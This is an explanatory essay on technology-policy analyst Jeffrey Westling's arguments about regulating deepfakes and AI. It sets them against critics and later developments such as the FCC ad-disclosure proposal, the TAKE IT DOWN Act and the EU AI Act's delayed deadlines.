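# Jeffrey Westling on AI regulation: existing law, proven harms and the case against precaution

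## Who Jeffrey Westling is and what he has written on AI

Jeffrey Westling is an American technology-policy analyst with a law degree who has written on artificial intelligence since 2019. He has worked at the R Street Institute, the American Action Forum (AAF) and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), all free-market or center-right research institutes. His AI writing is about deepfakes, which are realistic video, audio or images, made or altered with AI, that show something that did not happen. He advises lawmakers to weigh the harm a deepfake actually does, check whether a liar could do the same harm without AI, and be wary of rules that single out one technology.

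That advice is part of a wider dispute. Some analysts think laws against fraud, defamation and discrimination already cover most of what people do wrong with AI, and that legislators should add to them only where they find a gap. Others reply that some harms from AI could be too large or too sudden to wait for. Westling takes the first view, but he has argued for it in the narrow field of fake video, and it is not obvious how far his reasoning applies elsewhere.

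### Career

Westling came to AI from telecommunications. His current staff biography at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), *Jeffrey Westling*, lists a law degree from the University of Colorado and then a legal fellowship at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks. As a student he interned at places including the Department of Energy and AT&T's federal regulatory office. He joined R Street as a policy associate and became a fellow there, then moved to the American Action Forum as director of technology and innovation policy. He is now a senior scholar at ICLE, where he works mainly on broadband deployment and how the government manages radio spectrum. He has also sat on the FCC's Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee.

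AI is a sideline in Westling's career. An older American Action Forum biography, *Jeffrey Westling*, lists his research areas as telecommunications, online content policy and antitrust, and mentions deepfakes only among the subjects he discusses on panels. It also lists a first degree in ecology and evolutionary biology. He draws on that background in one of his 2019 essays, which explains why people believe what their friends post by describing how trust helped early human groups survive.

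Westling also writes against regulators on the right. The *Jeffrey Westling* page of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, lists him in the program of its October 2024 panel "The Conservative Weaponization of Government Against Tech". Later headlines from the International Center for Law & Economics show him commenting on the FCC's "news distortion" policy and its pressure on broadcasters.

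### The three institutes

The R Street Institute describes itself as a free-market think tank, and its letterhead carries the motto "Free Markets. Real Solutions." After Westling left, the institute submitted a filing on federal AI policy that credited "flexible, market-oriented governance principles" with the growth of the American digital economy. The filing is good evidence of the institute's outlook, but not of Westling's.

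The American Action Forum (AAF) is a center-right policy institute that takes no formal positions as an organization. Its analysts sign their own work, and readers can't safely attribute one analyst's view to another. This matters for Westling because AAF's general agenda on AI came from Will Rinehart, who then held the same director's post and wrote the primer that AAF's *Artificial Intelligence* announces. Rinehart warned that premature regulation would probably hurt innovation, and he wanted a mix of strategies rather than a single national one.

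ICLE, based in Portland, Oregon, promotes "law and economics", a method that judges legal rules by their effects on costs, incentives and consumers. It does not disclose its donors, but InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups, traced some donations through tax filings: $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021, $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation in 2022, and $100,000 the same year from the Computer and Communications Industry Association. The association represents technology companies, so it has a stake in how government treats them. But all three gifts came before Westling joined ICLE, and he signed every AI text listed below while at R Street or AAF, so ICLE's funding cannot explain what he wrote about deepfakes.

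ICLE's executive director, Ian Adams, used to run government affairs at R Street, and its editor-in-chief, R.J. Lehmann, helped found R Street. When Westling moved to ICLE, he stayed among colleagues with similar views.

### His AI texts in order

- 30 January 2019: *Deep Fakes: Let's Not Go Off the Deep End*, an essay for Techdirt, a technology-policy blog. Legislative proposals and dozens of opinion pieces had appeared within a few months, many of them predicting the end of truth in media. Westling compared the alarm with the one that greeted Adobe's Photoshop in 1990.
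- 28 February 2019: *Deception & Trust: A Deep Look at Deep Fakes*, again for Techdirt. With lawmakers now voicing concern, he turned to the psychology of why people believe and share false material.
- 3 June 2019: *Fool Me...You Can't Get Fooled Again*, an opinion piece for the news outlet Morning Consult, which he later cited on the dangers of cruder disinformation.
- July 2019: *Are Deep Fakes a Shallow Concern?*, a paper for TPRC, an academic conference on communications policy. It sets deepfakes in the history of deception and considers how society will probably respond. He revised it that October.
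- 8 January 2020: a letter to a House subcommittee on consumer protection, which was holding a hearing called "Americans at Risk: Manipulation and Deception in the Digital Age". Westling (2020) sent the members his conference paper and asked that any law address actual harms.
- 17 September 2024: comments to the FCC. The agency had proposed that radio and television stations disclose on air when a political advertisement contains AI-generated content, as the law firm Wiley reported in *FCC Releases NPRM on AI Disclosure Requirements for Political Ads* (2024). Westling (2024), in *Comments of Jeffrey Westling*, warned that a rule for television alone might mislead viewers about what they see online. A footnote makes clear that he speaks for himself and not for AAF.
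- Autumn 2024: the American Action Forum's *The Pros and Cons of the NO FAKES Act*, which he wrote with Barbara Batycka after senators introduced a bill against unauthorized digital copies of people.

His American Action Forum biography also credits him with written testimony to Congress and state legislatures, but gives no dates or subjects.

In his 2019 and 2020 texts, Westling mostly warned against laws that Congress had not yet written. By 2024 he had drafts to examine, and his writing became more technical.

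The article on the NO FAKES Act shows this best. The bill would give every person a federal intellectual property right in their own voice and likeness. Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover intellectual property claims, so a person could sue the platform as well as whoever made the fake. A platform would escape liability if it took the fake down as soon as "technically and practically feasible". Otherwise it could owe the greater of $5,000 per violation or the victim's actual damages plus the profits from the fake.

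Westling and Batycka expected platforms to remove almost anything that drew a complaint, including lawful parody, because removing content is easy and refusing risks a lawsuit. They also thought the exemptions, such as the one for "bona fide news", were too vague to reassure anyone. They asked Congress to clarify the wording but did not reject the new right.

Westling had used the same reasoning in April 2020, in a Techdirt essay on the EARN IT Act, a bill about child sexual abuse material, not AI. He wrote that ambiguous liability leads companies to err on the side of caution and delete legitimate posts. The worry about lawful speech continued after the 2024 bill. In 2026, members of Congress introduced a new version, which Senator Blackburn's office announced in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. After the Senate Judiciary Committee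 advanced it, Inserra (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, attacked it in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship* as a threat to speech made with AI.

Westling's employers have published a good deal of writing on AI that is not credited to him. Angela Luna wrote the American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI*, on who is legally responsible for what a chatbot produces. The American Action Forum's *Compendium of AAF Insights on Artificial Intelligence*, which covers chip export controls, open-source models and state laws, has no named authors. At ICLE, Eric Fruits, Ben Sperry and Kristian Stout wrote the AI comments that the center sent to the White House in October 2025. ICLE also commented on an AI policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in July 2026, and the scholars named in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Ben Sperry Mentioned in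 Tech Times on FTC AI Policy Statement* were Sperry, Daniel Gilman and Geoffrey Manne.

Each of Westling's own texts responds to a particular dispute about fake media. Together they do not form a general theory of AI regulation, and he does not present them as one. Readers have to infer his view on whether government should license the most capable AI models, and such inferences get weaker as the subject moves further from deception.

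Westling's writing on antitrust gives some basis for inferring how he approaches regulation. When the Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, he wrote in Techdirt that current antitrust law would correct any real harm to competition, and he criticized a House report that proposed changing the legal standard. He takes roughly the same approach to deepfakes, first identifying the harm and then asking whether existing law already addresses it.

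But Westling now appears less firmly opposed to regulation than he was in his January 2019 essay, where he expected society to find ways of mitigating the new harms "on its own". A year later he told the House subcommittee that Congress "may indeed have a role to play". By 2024 he accepted that disclosure rules could benefit the public if the FCC coordinated them with the Federal Election Commission.

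### The terms of the debate

Suppose a thief uses AI software to copy a young woman's voice. He calls her grandfather and begs in her voice for bail money, and the grandfather wires his savings to the thief.

A *harm-based rule* applies when someone causes an injury or commits a wrongful act, whatever tool they used. In a fraud case, for example, a prosecutor has to prove that the caller lied to get money, whether the voice came from software or a human mimic.

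A *technology-specific rule* applies when someone uses a particular tool. For example, a statute might require anyone who places a call with a synthetic voice to say so. A thief who used such a voice to steal someone's savings would break it, but so would a clinic that forgot the disclosure on its appointment reminders, while a human mimic who stole the same savings would not. Critics of such rules usually start from this mismatch between the rule and the harm. The best reply is that software lets one thief call thousands of pensioners, far more than a mimic could. Westling conceded a version of this point in his first Techdirt essay, where he noted that anyone with a smartphone can make a deepfake, so more of them may circulate.

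Rules also differ in when they apply. An *ex ante* rule imposes duties before any harm occurs, and an *ex post* rule assigns liability or punishment afterwards. Ex post rules leave honest users alone, but they may do little for a pensioner whose money has already gone abroad. Ex ante rules might save the money, at a cost to everyone who has to comply. (The precautionary principle, the view that a serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proven it, is the broadest argument for them.) The two distinctions are independent, so the pensioner's case allows four kinds of rule:

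| | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-based | Banks must hold any transfer that looks like fraud, whatever the trick behind it | Prosecutors charge the caller with fraud |
| Technology-specific | Callers must announce a synthetic voice | Courts lengthen a fraudster's sentence if he used AI |

The FCC's 2024 proposal belongs with the announcement rule. It would have imposed a duty on stations before they aired any advertisement containing AI-generated content, whether or not the advertisement deceived anyone. The NO FAKES Act is harder to classify because it too applies only to computer-generated copies, but it works mostly through lawsuits after the fact. It would also give the right to sue to the granddaughter, whose voice the thief copied, while her grandfather would still have to rely on fraud law.

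Existing law is not always harm-based, though people often confuse the two. American robocall law predates the current worry about deepfakes, and the New York State Bar Association notes that it lets the FCC fine illegal robocallers and lets the people they call sue them. If our thief had automated his calls, the pensioner might well have a claim under it. But the law depends on how someone placed the call, so it is an old technology-specific rule. People also often overlook that a rule can be both technology-specific and harm-based. Luna advises Congress to legislate against "specific, well-defined harms", which sounds harm-based, but her example is bills on deepfakes. A statute against deepfake fraud would require both a deepfake and an injury.

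*Light-touch regulation* means relying on existing law, voluntary standards and narrow new rules, with no general system for approving or licensing a technology. In the pensioner's case, companies could sell voice software without a permit, and the state would prosecute the thief for fraud. Software companies might agree among themselves to check that a speaker consents before they copy a voice, and the legislature would pass a narrow new rule only if these measures left a gap.

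The fullest statement of this approach from any of Westling's three employers comes from Fruits, Sperry and Stout. Stout says in the International Center for Law & Economics' (ICLE) *ICLE Scholars Argue Federal Preemption Key to AI Innovation* (2025) that agencies should first clarify how technology-neutral laws apply to AI and permit real-world experiments, and write targeted rules only once they have the evidence. The comments also call for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Under the plan ICLE put to the White House, states could not regulate how companies design or train AI models, but they would keep their general consumer-protection laws. The pensioner's home state, for example, could still pursue the man who robbed him but could not tell the software company how to build its voice model.

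## Should law target AI or the harm? His argument from deepfakes

In June 2019 the House intelligence committee held a hearing on deepfakes and national security, and Westling sent it a written statement. Westling (2019), in *Testimony on Deepfakes before the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, argued in four steps:

1. New tools for faking media have caused the same alarm before.
2. Society adapted to Photoshop without major legislation.
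3. Whether people believe a fake depends mostly on who shared it and what they already think, and much less on how real it looks.
4. Deepfakes alone therefore do not justify broad new rules for speech, online platforms or the technology.

### The comparison with Photoshop

As evidence of earlier alarm, Westling cites a 1990 *Newsweek* article, "When Photographs Lie", published the year Adobe released Photoshop. Its writers feared that governments with something to hide, such as China's after the Beijing massacre, would no longer need to worry about photographers.

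That did not happen, and Westling explains why. Jokes about clumsy edits, such as those that left a model with an extra hand, taught people that photographs could be faked. Scandals did the same, as when *Time* darkened O.J. Simpson's face on its cover in 1994. To regain readers' trust, news organizations wrote codes of ethics, and the *Los Angeles Times* fired a war photographer who had merged two pictures.

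He expected video to go the same way. A few weeks before the hearing, someone slowed down a recording of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi to make her seem drunk, and Facebook users shared it millions of times. *The Washington Post* exposed the trick, and the cable networks covered it at length. Westling thought the coverage had warned millions of people about video in general. The clip also supports his case because its maker needed no AI. He predicts in the abstract of his conference paper, *Are Deep Fakes a Shallow Concern?*, that people will develop "proxy mechanisms" for judging whether a video is reliable. Checking who published the video would be one such mechanism.

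Photoshop is only one precedent, though, and it turned out fairly well. In the 1990s a fairly small number of editors decided which photographs most people saw, so a code of ethics at a few large organizations had a large effect. Westling admits that journalists' checks may work less well as fewer people rely on traditional news.

### Who believes a fake, and why

To support the claim about trust, Westling cites a survey experiment in which people trusted an article more when someone they already trusted had shared it. He also mentions Trump supporters who insisted that a photograph of the 2017 inauguration showed a fuller crowd than it did, even with a comparison photograph beside it.

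Westling cites a study by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus in which almost 30 percent of the subjects "remembered" an event the researchers had made up. Loftus's team gave 24 adults a booklet of four childhood stories, supposedly all from a relative. Three were true, and the fourth was an invented account of getting lost in a shopping mall. Seven of the 24 came to remember it, partly or fully.

Westling concludes that a liar can deceive people with a written story and doesn't need realistic video. Loftus's study supports this, but she didn't show anyone a fake video, so her result doesn't show whether video would have fooled 30 percent of the subjects or 80 percent. The subjects also thought the story came from their own family, so the study is better evidence that people believe a trusted source than that realism doesn't matter.

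Westling also describes a doctored picture of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 Parkland school shooting, that made her appear to tear up the Constitution. By his figures, people had liked or shared the fake about 5,000 times before journalists debunked it, while a single tweet exposing it drew more than 350,000 likes and shares. *Deep Fakes*, by the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019), opens with the same picture as a cautionary tale, because many people believed it. Both readings can be right, since likes and shares measure how far a correction traveled, not whether it reached the people who had believed the fake.

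### What he wanted Congress to do

Westling told the committee that "harm can and will occur while society adapts to deepfakes", and he asked members to shorten that period by educating the public. His model for this education was a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which Barack Obama seems to deliver a warning about fake news, until the viewer learns that the comedian Jordan Peele is supplying the voice.

Danielle Citron, testifying at the same hearing, warned that this remedy could create a "Liar's Dividend", because the more people know about deepfakes, the more easily someone can dismiss a genuine recording as fake (Citron 2019, *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*). She still favored public education, provided that it warned people about this effect. Westling's "proxy mechanisms" are a partial answer, since checking the source gives viewers some protection against both fakes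 and false denials. They help less when a genuine recording comes from an unknown bystander.

Three months before the hearing, the R Street Institute (2019) had published a two-page brief by Westling and his colleague Charles Duan that came closer to a legislative proposal. They wanted any new law to target the person who makes and shares a harmful fake, and to leave the technology and Section 230 alone. If platforms became liable, they argued, some would delete lawful posts and others might stop moderating. They also had some confidence in detection software, such as programs that spot unnatural blinking, and expected detectors to keep adapting as the fakes improved.

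Westling made much the same argument in his January 2020 letter to the House consumer-protection subcommittee. He added that focusing too much on deepfakes could distract its members from cruder disinformation that exploits people's trust more effectively.

### Labels on political advertisements

Westling criticized the FCC's 2024 proposal to require on-air notices about AI-generated content in political ads. According to the law firm Pillsbury, stations would also have had to ask each political advertiser about AI-generated content and record any use of it in their public files.

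Westling (2024) argued in *Comments on Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* that campaigns can mislead voters without AI. A viewer who trusts a cable network may believe a real pundit's baseless claim as readily as a fake video. A deepfake can also backfire. When Donald Trump reposted an AI-generated image of Taylor Swift endorsing him, much of the coverage focused on the fact that it was fake. Westling suspected that actors posing as "Swifties for Trump" would have attracted far less attention.

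He also argued that the labels might mislead viewers. The FCC has no power over online campaign ads, and by May 2024 both presidential campaigns had spent more on digital ads than on television. People who got used to seeing AI labels on television might assume that an unlabeled ad on YouTube was authentic. That is plausible, but he cites no experiment showing that viewers reason this way.

His last objection was that stations would have to question advertisers, keep records and perhaps pay fines, while the internet companies competing for the same advertisers would not. Campaigns that disliked the label could move their money online. He gives no estimate of the cost. The FCC notes that its hoax rule and several other obligations already apply only to broadcasters, whose licenses require them to serve the public interest.

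Even so, Westling did not ask the commission to drop the idea. He thought disclosure could benefit the public if the FCC

- had the legal authority and acted together with the Federal Election Commission (FEC),
- defined clearly which content needed a label,
- kept the paperwork small, and
- spared stations heavy penalties for AI content they did not know about.

The objection about unlabeled online ads is an argument for consistency. If labels in one place make people too trusting of ads in another, lawmakers could fix that by requiring labels on every political ad or on none. Some broadcasters seemed to prefer a wider approach. In TV Technology's *FCC Proposed AI Rules for Broadcasters Risk "Doing More Harm Than Good"*, Rick Kaplan of the National Association of Broadcasters argues that Congress, rather than the FCC, should deal with AI misinformation. Westling's request for coordination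 with the FEC, which oversees paid online advertising in federal races, also suggests a wider approach.

But Westling's best example, the Swift image, falls outside even a joint rule, because an ordinary user posted it and Trump then shared it. To require a label on it, Congress would have to regulate what private citizens post, and Westling had argued in 2019 against rules that broad. His objection therefore supports a wider rule for paid ads. It counts against all labels only if viewers can't tell an ad from a post.

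### Replies, and the end of the proposal

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, filed comments two weeks before Westling did and wanted a stronger rule. Its *Comment on Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024) objected that the FCC's vague notice would treat an AI-generated jingle like a deepfake of a rival candidate. A dishonest campaign could exploit that by adding a little AI to an ad so that the label would cast doubt on a true clip. EPIC asked for labels that specify what AI had produced, such as a candidate's image.

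EPIC also urged the FCC to restrict stations from knowingly airing deceptive AI content. It came close to Westling's principle here, because it saw "no meaningful distinction" between AI and other content under the FCC's existing policies on hoaxes and distorted news. However, the hoax rule is a weak basis for policing campaign ads because it covers only false reports of a crime or catastrophe. Stations must also run candidates' ads unaltered, and the free-speech group FIRE (2024) argued that the proposal would put them in an unfair position. FIRE was a harsher critic than Westling, denying that the FCC had the authority to act at all and expecting political opponents to abuse the complaint process.

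Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, appeals in *New FCC AI Disclosure Rule Is a Desperately Needed Safeguard for Elections* to a right to know when an ad uses AI. This is the hardest objection for Westling to answer, because a voter can want that information even when the ad fools nobody. Weissman also warns that deepfakes might distort or even decide elections, a factual prediction that is much easier to test.

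The FCC advanced the proposal by a 3–2 party-line vote but never adopted the rule. Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, attacked it as a last-minute control on political speech. Two days after Westling filed his comments, the FEC declined to write its own AI rule and announced that its existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate applies whatever technology a campaign uses. Carr later became the FCC's chairman, and Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, reported that the agency had cut roughly 1,274 rule provisions in a year.

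### Elections and fraud since 2024

Shortly before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, automated calls imitating Joe Biden's voice told voters to stay home. Fortune (2024) reported that the FCC then confirmed that existing law covered cloned voices in robocalls. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025. Existing law applied to this deepfake through telephone rules, but the charges that dealt with the deception itself failed.

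The number of AI-made or AI-enhanced campaign ads in the 2026 midterms rose from 33 in May to at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Of these ads, 69 percent carried no AI disclaimer. By June, more than 30 states had passed laws on AI in political ads, according to the law firm Wiley in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). The missing disclaimers show that this patchwork of state laws leaves many viewers uninformed about AI in the ads they see. They don't prove that campaigns broke those laws, since many of the laws cover only deceptive uses and some states have none.

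The ads did not stop James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas and one of the most heavily deepfaked candidates, from winning. Reuters (2026) described a Republican ad in which a computer-made Talarico recites his own old social media posts, with the words "AI-generated" in small type in a corner. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the tools.

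This supports Westling's prediction more than Weissman's, but the evidence is thin because nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the fakes. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) described a meeting of researchers days before the vote and concluded that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remained open.

Westling's confidence in detection has held up less well. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, in which most popular chatbots could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. Specialist detectors may do better, but many voters are more likely to ask a chatbot. Ahmed also describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write almost 100 false news stories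 under the names of seven invented reporters. That fits Westling's view that plain text in a trusted outlet can deceive people as a deepfake does, although the operatives used AI to produce the text.

Fraud is a harder case for him. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. He then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like his chief financial officer and colleagues, and sent the thieves about $25 million. Westling argues that people rely on who is speaking more than on how real a video looks. In this fraud, as in the false call to the grandfather, the thieves used realistic fakes to impersonate someone the victim trusted. Westling's testimony covers strangers' videos spreading through a network of friends but does not address impersonation of a friend.

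The case weakens the claim that realism matters little, but it does not refute his preference for harm-based rules, because fraud law covers this theft.

### Sexual deepfakes

All of this concerns deepfakes that do damage by fooling someone, but a sexual deepfake can ruin its victim's life even when every viewer knows it is fake.

Citron told the committee about Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who had exposed political corruption. Anonymous users circulated a fake sex video of her, along with her address and phone number. She received death and rape threats, and for weeks she could not write and could barely eat. Noelle Martin, an Australian, posted pictures while in high school that someone later put into pornography. The police told her they could do nothing.

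Westling's testimony does not mention such cases, though he had raised them in his January 2019 Techdirt essay. There he called the material "appalling" and noted that Reddit had banned the forum that popularized it. He suggested that public outrage would make people more aware of the technology, "potentially stemming harms". Awareness might help a politician shown taking a bribe in a fake video, because voters would learn to doubt it, but it does little for Ayyub, whose suffering was not caused by people believing the video was real.

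His other principle survives much better. A legislator who starts from actual harms, as he advised in 2020, would find one here at once and would then ask which laws already cover it. Citron listed several, and she agreed with him that Congress should not ban the technology. Spivak (2019), in a law review article, likewise looked to defamation, privacy claims and the right of publicity for remedies. Each has a weak spot when the fake is sexual and viewers know it is fake:

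| Existing law | What it requires | Weak spot |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A damaging false statement of fact | A clip labeled as fake may not state any fact |
| False light | A harmful false impression of the victim | Viewers who know the clip is fake may form no such impression |
| Right of publicity | Financial gain from the victim's likeness | Many makers earn nothing |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Extreme and outrageous conduct | The victim must find the maker and pay for a lawsuit |
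| Cyberstalking | Persistent targeting of a person | A single upload may not be enough |

Laws against "revenge porn" seemed to fit the problem better, but legislators had often written them for genuine private images, and a deepfake usually puts the victim's face on someone else's body. *Pornographic Deepfakes* (Delfino, 2019) argued for making such deepfakes a federal crime, and many states later extended their own laws to cover them.

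Citron also stressed the practical obstacles to suing. Victims often cannot identify the maker, who may live abroad or have no money to pay damages, and Section 230 protects the platform. A harm-based law can therefore seem adequate but leave a victim with nobody to sue.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress filled part of the gap in May 2025 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or "digital forgeries". For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, which can be psychological. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty.

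The criminal part is mainly a harm-based rule. It punishes a person for an injury and treats real and fake images in much the same way. A forgery must be made with software, AI or some other technological means, so a forger can't avoid the rule by using Photoshop instead of AI, but a painter working by hand would fall outside it. The definition also requires that a reasonable person could not tell the forgery from an authentic image. That requirement is odd because the injury doesn't depend on anyone believing the image is real, and a defendant might argue that it exempts a crude or plainly labeled fake.

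Westling does not appear to have published anything on the act. Its criminal part comes close to what he and Duan recommended in 2019, a narrow law aimed at the person who shares the fake. The removal duty goes against their advice to leave platforms alone. It is also open to the objection he later made to the NO FAKES Act, that a company facing a deadline and a penalty will delete content before checking it. Yet removal is the only part that helps a victim who cannot find out who made the video. Someone in Ayyub's position would need only to identify the video and send a request. The platform would also have to make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies. But she would need to send a separate request to each platform that carried the video, and the act gives her no right to sue the person who made it.

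## Precaution, the EU AI Act and competition with China

Westling does not appear to have signed anything on the European Union's AI Act, a general AI law for the United States, or competition with China over AI. His closest work is two articles on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), another European law, which makes the largest online platforms open their services to rivals and stops them from favoring their own products. The DMA applies ex ante, so a platform must comply even if nobody has shown that its conduct hurt consumers.

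Westling criticized the draft Digital Markets Act in *Europe's Digital Markets Act Has Global Implications* (American Action Forum, April 2022). He thought European regulators were making up for disappointing antitrust cases when they should have been looking for a market failure. He accepted that the practices in question could harm competition, but he wanted lawmakers to weigh that harm against lower prices and better security. He mentioned China only in an aside, where he expected the law to hurt Apple and help Samsung, Xiaomi and Huawei. *DMA Goes Into Effect* (2024), also for the Forum, described early complaints from Europeans that they could no longer click through to Google Maps from a search page. It also reported that airlines and restaurants were losing visitors while comparison sites gained them. Westling advised Congress to study these effects before copying the law.

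Westling was in effect telling Congress to wait and see how the DMA worked in Europe, and he might well say the same about the AI Act. But the DMA covers only a handful of companies, some of which regulators had investigated for years, and legislators know much less about what AI will do. Westling does not himself make a general argument about regulating under that kind of uncertainty. Adam Thierer, whom he cites, does, as do Westling's current colleagues at ICLE.

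### Two versions of the precautionary principle

In its weak form, the precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against a serious threat. Governments endorsed this version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which covers only "cost-effective measures". The strong form shifts the burden of proof, so anyone who wants to introduce a technology must first show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, comes close to this. The weak form might justify making AI companies report accidents, while the strong form might keep a model off the market until its developer proved it could not do serious harm.

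The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because restrictions carry risks too. If a regulator holds back a program that detects tumors until someone proves it safe, some patients will die of tumors it would have found. Taken literally, the principle therefore forbids both releasing the program and withholding it. The weak form avoids this problem, but it requires so little that most critics of AI regulation could accept it.

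### Technopanics and strategic forbearance

Thierer is now a senior fellow at R Street. Westling cites his work on "technopanics", intense public and political reactions to a new technology that go well beyond the evidence. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), Thierer argued that they recur because people remember the past too fondly, bad news sells, and some companies and advocacy groups profit from exaggerating a threat. He preferred education and gradual adaptation to bans and anticipatory regulation. Westling's argument from Photoshop applies the same idea to fake video.

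This argument relies on a biased selection of cases. Critics call alarms "technopanics" when they turned out to be exaggerated, and nobody uses the term for the early warnings about asbestos or leaded gasoline. Past false alarms don't show that a new warning is false, though they are a reason to ask for evidence.

Fruits, Sperry and Stout make the economic case for "strategic forbearance" in the International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*. The term means relying on existing laws until there is evidence that new ones are needed. Their main worry is that early rules are written in ignorance and then stay on the books. American safety standards, for example, require a car's brakes to work by foot control, which made sense until engineers began designing cars without drivers. General Motors asked for an exemption for such a car in January 2018. The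 regulator took 15 months to invite public comment on the request, and GM withdrew it in 2020 before getting a decision.

The benefits that such rules prevent are also hard to see. A patient may find out that a program misread her scan, but she won't know that a better one never reached her hospital. Fruits, Sperry and Stout warn that the medical device approval process could keep a diagnostic program in its first and least accurate version.

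They also appeal to "option value", the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. To take a made-up example, suppose a legislature sees a one-in-five chance that a new product will do $100 million of damage, $10 million of it in the first year. A rule would prevent the damage but cost $15 million in lost benefits, and nobody could repeal it. After a year, everyone will know whether the product is harmful.

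| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Regulate now | $15 million |
| Never regulate | 1/5 × $100 million = $20 million |
| Wait a year, then regulate only if the product is harmful | 1/5 × ($10 million + $15 million) = $5 million |

Waiting is by far the best choice here, though regulating now is better than never regulating. But if all the damage came in the first year, waiting would cost $20 million and the legislature should act at once. The argument for waiting therefore depends on harm arriving gradually enough for people to learn from it, and critics who worry about catastrophic AI accidents deny that it will.

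Fruits, Sperry and Stout's best precedent is private spaceflight. In 2004 Congress stopped the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to explain the risks and get each passenger's informed consent. A private space industry has since developed, and the authors give the policy much of the credit.

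They also mention that the FAA kept its power to license launches and to protect the general public. A space tourist chooses the risk, but a grandfather who hears a cloned voice on the phone does not. For AI, the precedent therefore supports waiting when only willing users are in danger, and licensing, which light-touch regulation rules out, when other people are. Congress has also extended the ban on passenger rules several times, now until 2028, so a pause for learning can last much longer than planned. Thierer (2025) proposed a similar pause for AI in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

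### How the EU AI Act works

The European Union decided not to wait. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and, as Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain, it builds on European product-safety law. A company that sells toys in Europe must meet safety requirements before they reach the shops, and the act treats risky AI systems in much the same way. It sorts them into tiers:

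| Risk | Example | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Scoring citizens on their social behavior | Ban |
| High | Sorting job applications, grading exams, assessing loans | Manage risks, keep records, provide human oversight and check the system before sale |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No new duties |

The European Commission's 2021 proposal focused on uses like these. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), Parliament and the member states later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers of general-purpose models must document how a model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer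 of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. Mills also cites the Commission's estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 each to the cost of certain high-risk systems. That amount would be negligible for a large company but might be significant for a startup with several products.

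By Westling's standards, the act is clearly flawed because it imposes new duties when a program screens job applicants but not when a recruiter does, even though a biased recruiter can reject the same people as a biased program. Defenders can reply that one program may screen applicants for hundreds of employers, and that rejected applicants are unlikely to find out why.

The act's rule on deepfakes comes closest to Westling's own subject, and it avoids one of his objections to the FCC's proposal. Anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose it, online as well as on television, so viewers have less reason to trust an unlabeled ad on YouTube. But the rule doesn't cover personal use, so a private citizen who made the Taylor Swift image for fun would not have to label it.

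### The delay

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify the EU's technology laws. Euronews (2025) reported that it would postpone the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, less than a week before the original deadline. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, still gained its powers over general-purpose models that August, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates for the rest:

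- 2 December 2026: watermarks on AI-generated content
- 2 December 2027: high-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control
- 2 August 2028: AI built into products such as lifts and toys

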